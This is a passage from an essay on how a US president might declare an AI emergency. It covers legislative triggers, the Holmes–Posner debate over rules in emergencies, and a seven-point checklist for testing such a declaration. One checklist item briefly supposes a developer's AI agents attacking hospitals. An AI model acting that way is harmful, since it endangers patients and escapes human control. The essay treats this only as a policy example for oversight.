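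The trigger would be useless in a case that Congress had not foreseen, so the president would need to keep the general powers as well. Getting Congress to write the trigger is the greater difficulty. Posner and Vermeule's theory predicts that members won't bother before a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face may have given them a reason to act, since it was public and alarming but did limited damage.

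### A checklist for an AI declaration

Stephen Holmes, a law professor who disagrees with Posner, once took his badly injured daughter to an emergency room. Before her transfusion, one nurse read out the blood type from the bag and another read it from her chart, then they swapped and read both again. As Posner recounts, Holmes concluded that people need rules most in an emergency, because simple mistakes are likely and deadly. Posner replied that good doctors treat such rules as presumptions and sometimes break them, for example by not washing their hands if the tap water is contaminated.

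The questions below are presumptions of the same kind. A president might have a good reason for failing one on the first day, but should be able to state it, and should have fewer excuses by the end of the first month.

1. Does the declaration identify a dated event or test result and the AI system involved? "The growth of superintelligence" is neither.
2. Who established the facts, and can an expert outside the White House check them? A secret test may be genuine, but somebody in Congress should have seen it.
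3. Is the danger sudden, or is the president using the declaration to get something that Congress has already refused? The border wall is the obvious warning.
4. Does the declaration name its statutes, and do the facts meet the test in each? If it relies on IEEPA, look for a foreign source.
5. Would the orders reduce the danger that the declaration describes? Taking a government stake in a developer would not stop its agents from attacking hospitals.
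6. Do the orders treat developers with similar models alike? If they single out a company that has recently criticized the president, look for evidence that its model is more dangerous than the others.
7. When do the orders end, and who must act to extend them? An order that stays in force until the president changes his mind needs a much better justification than one that expires in two weeks.
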